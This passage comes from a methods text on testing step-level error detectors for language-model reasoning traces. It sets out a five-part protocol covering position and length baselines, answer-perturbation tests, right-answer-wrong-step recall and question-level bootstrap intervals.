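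Neither study measured step labels. To test whether seeing the verdict on the answer changes them, the builder could have the same annotator label one set of traces twice, once with the verdict and once without it, and count the steps whose labels change.

### A test protocol

These checks need few resources compared with labelling the data:

1. **Position, length and cue words.** Train a boosted classifier on each step's number, its length and its cue words, using the same labels and the same split by question. Add the length of the trace if the detector sees finished traces. Then add the detector's score to this baseline and report the gain. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for short answers to cybersecurity questions, and adding hidden states to a strong baseline raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on the other.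 Subhnil's group fixed a minimum gain of 0.05 before testing, which its correctness probe failed to reach.
2. **Steps at the same position.** Report the AUROC for pairs of steps at similar positions, and repeat the training with labels shuffled within each position.
3. **The two answer tests.** Apply FORCE and REMOVE, recompute any hidden states and compare the results with those on unmodified traces. REMOVE should also delete the answer where it appears in the working. A detector that reads from left to right will give the earlier steps the same scores whatever happens to the answer, so for such a detector these tests matter only for the verdict at the end.
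4. **Right answers with wrong steps.** Report recall and false alarms separately for traces that contain an error but end in the right answer. A detector that only predicts the outcome will miss nearly all of these errors. ProcessBench includes such solutions.
5. **Confidence intervals.** Draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the traces and steps for each question together, and recompute the difference between the detector and the baseline each time. Resampling single steps would make the interval too narrow.
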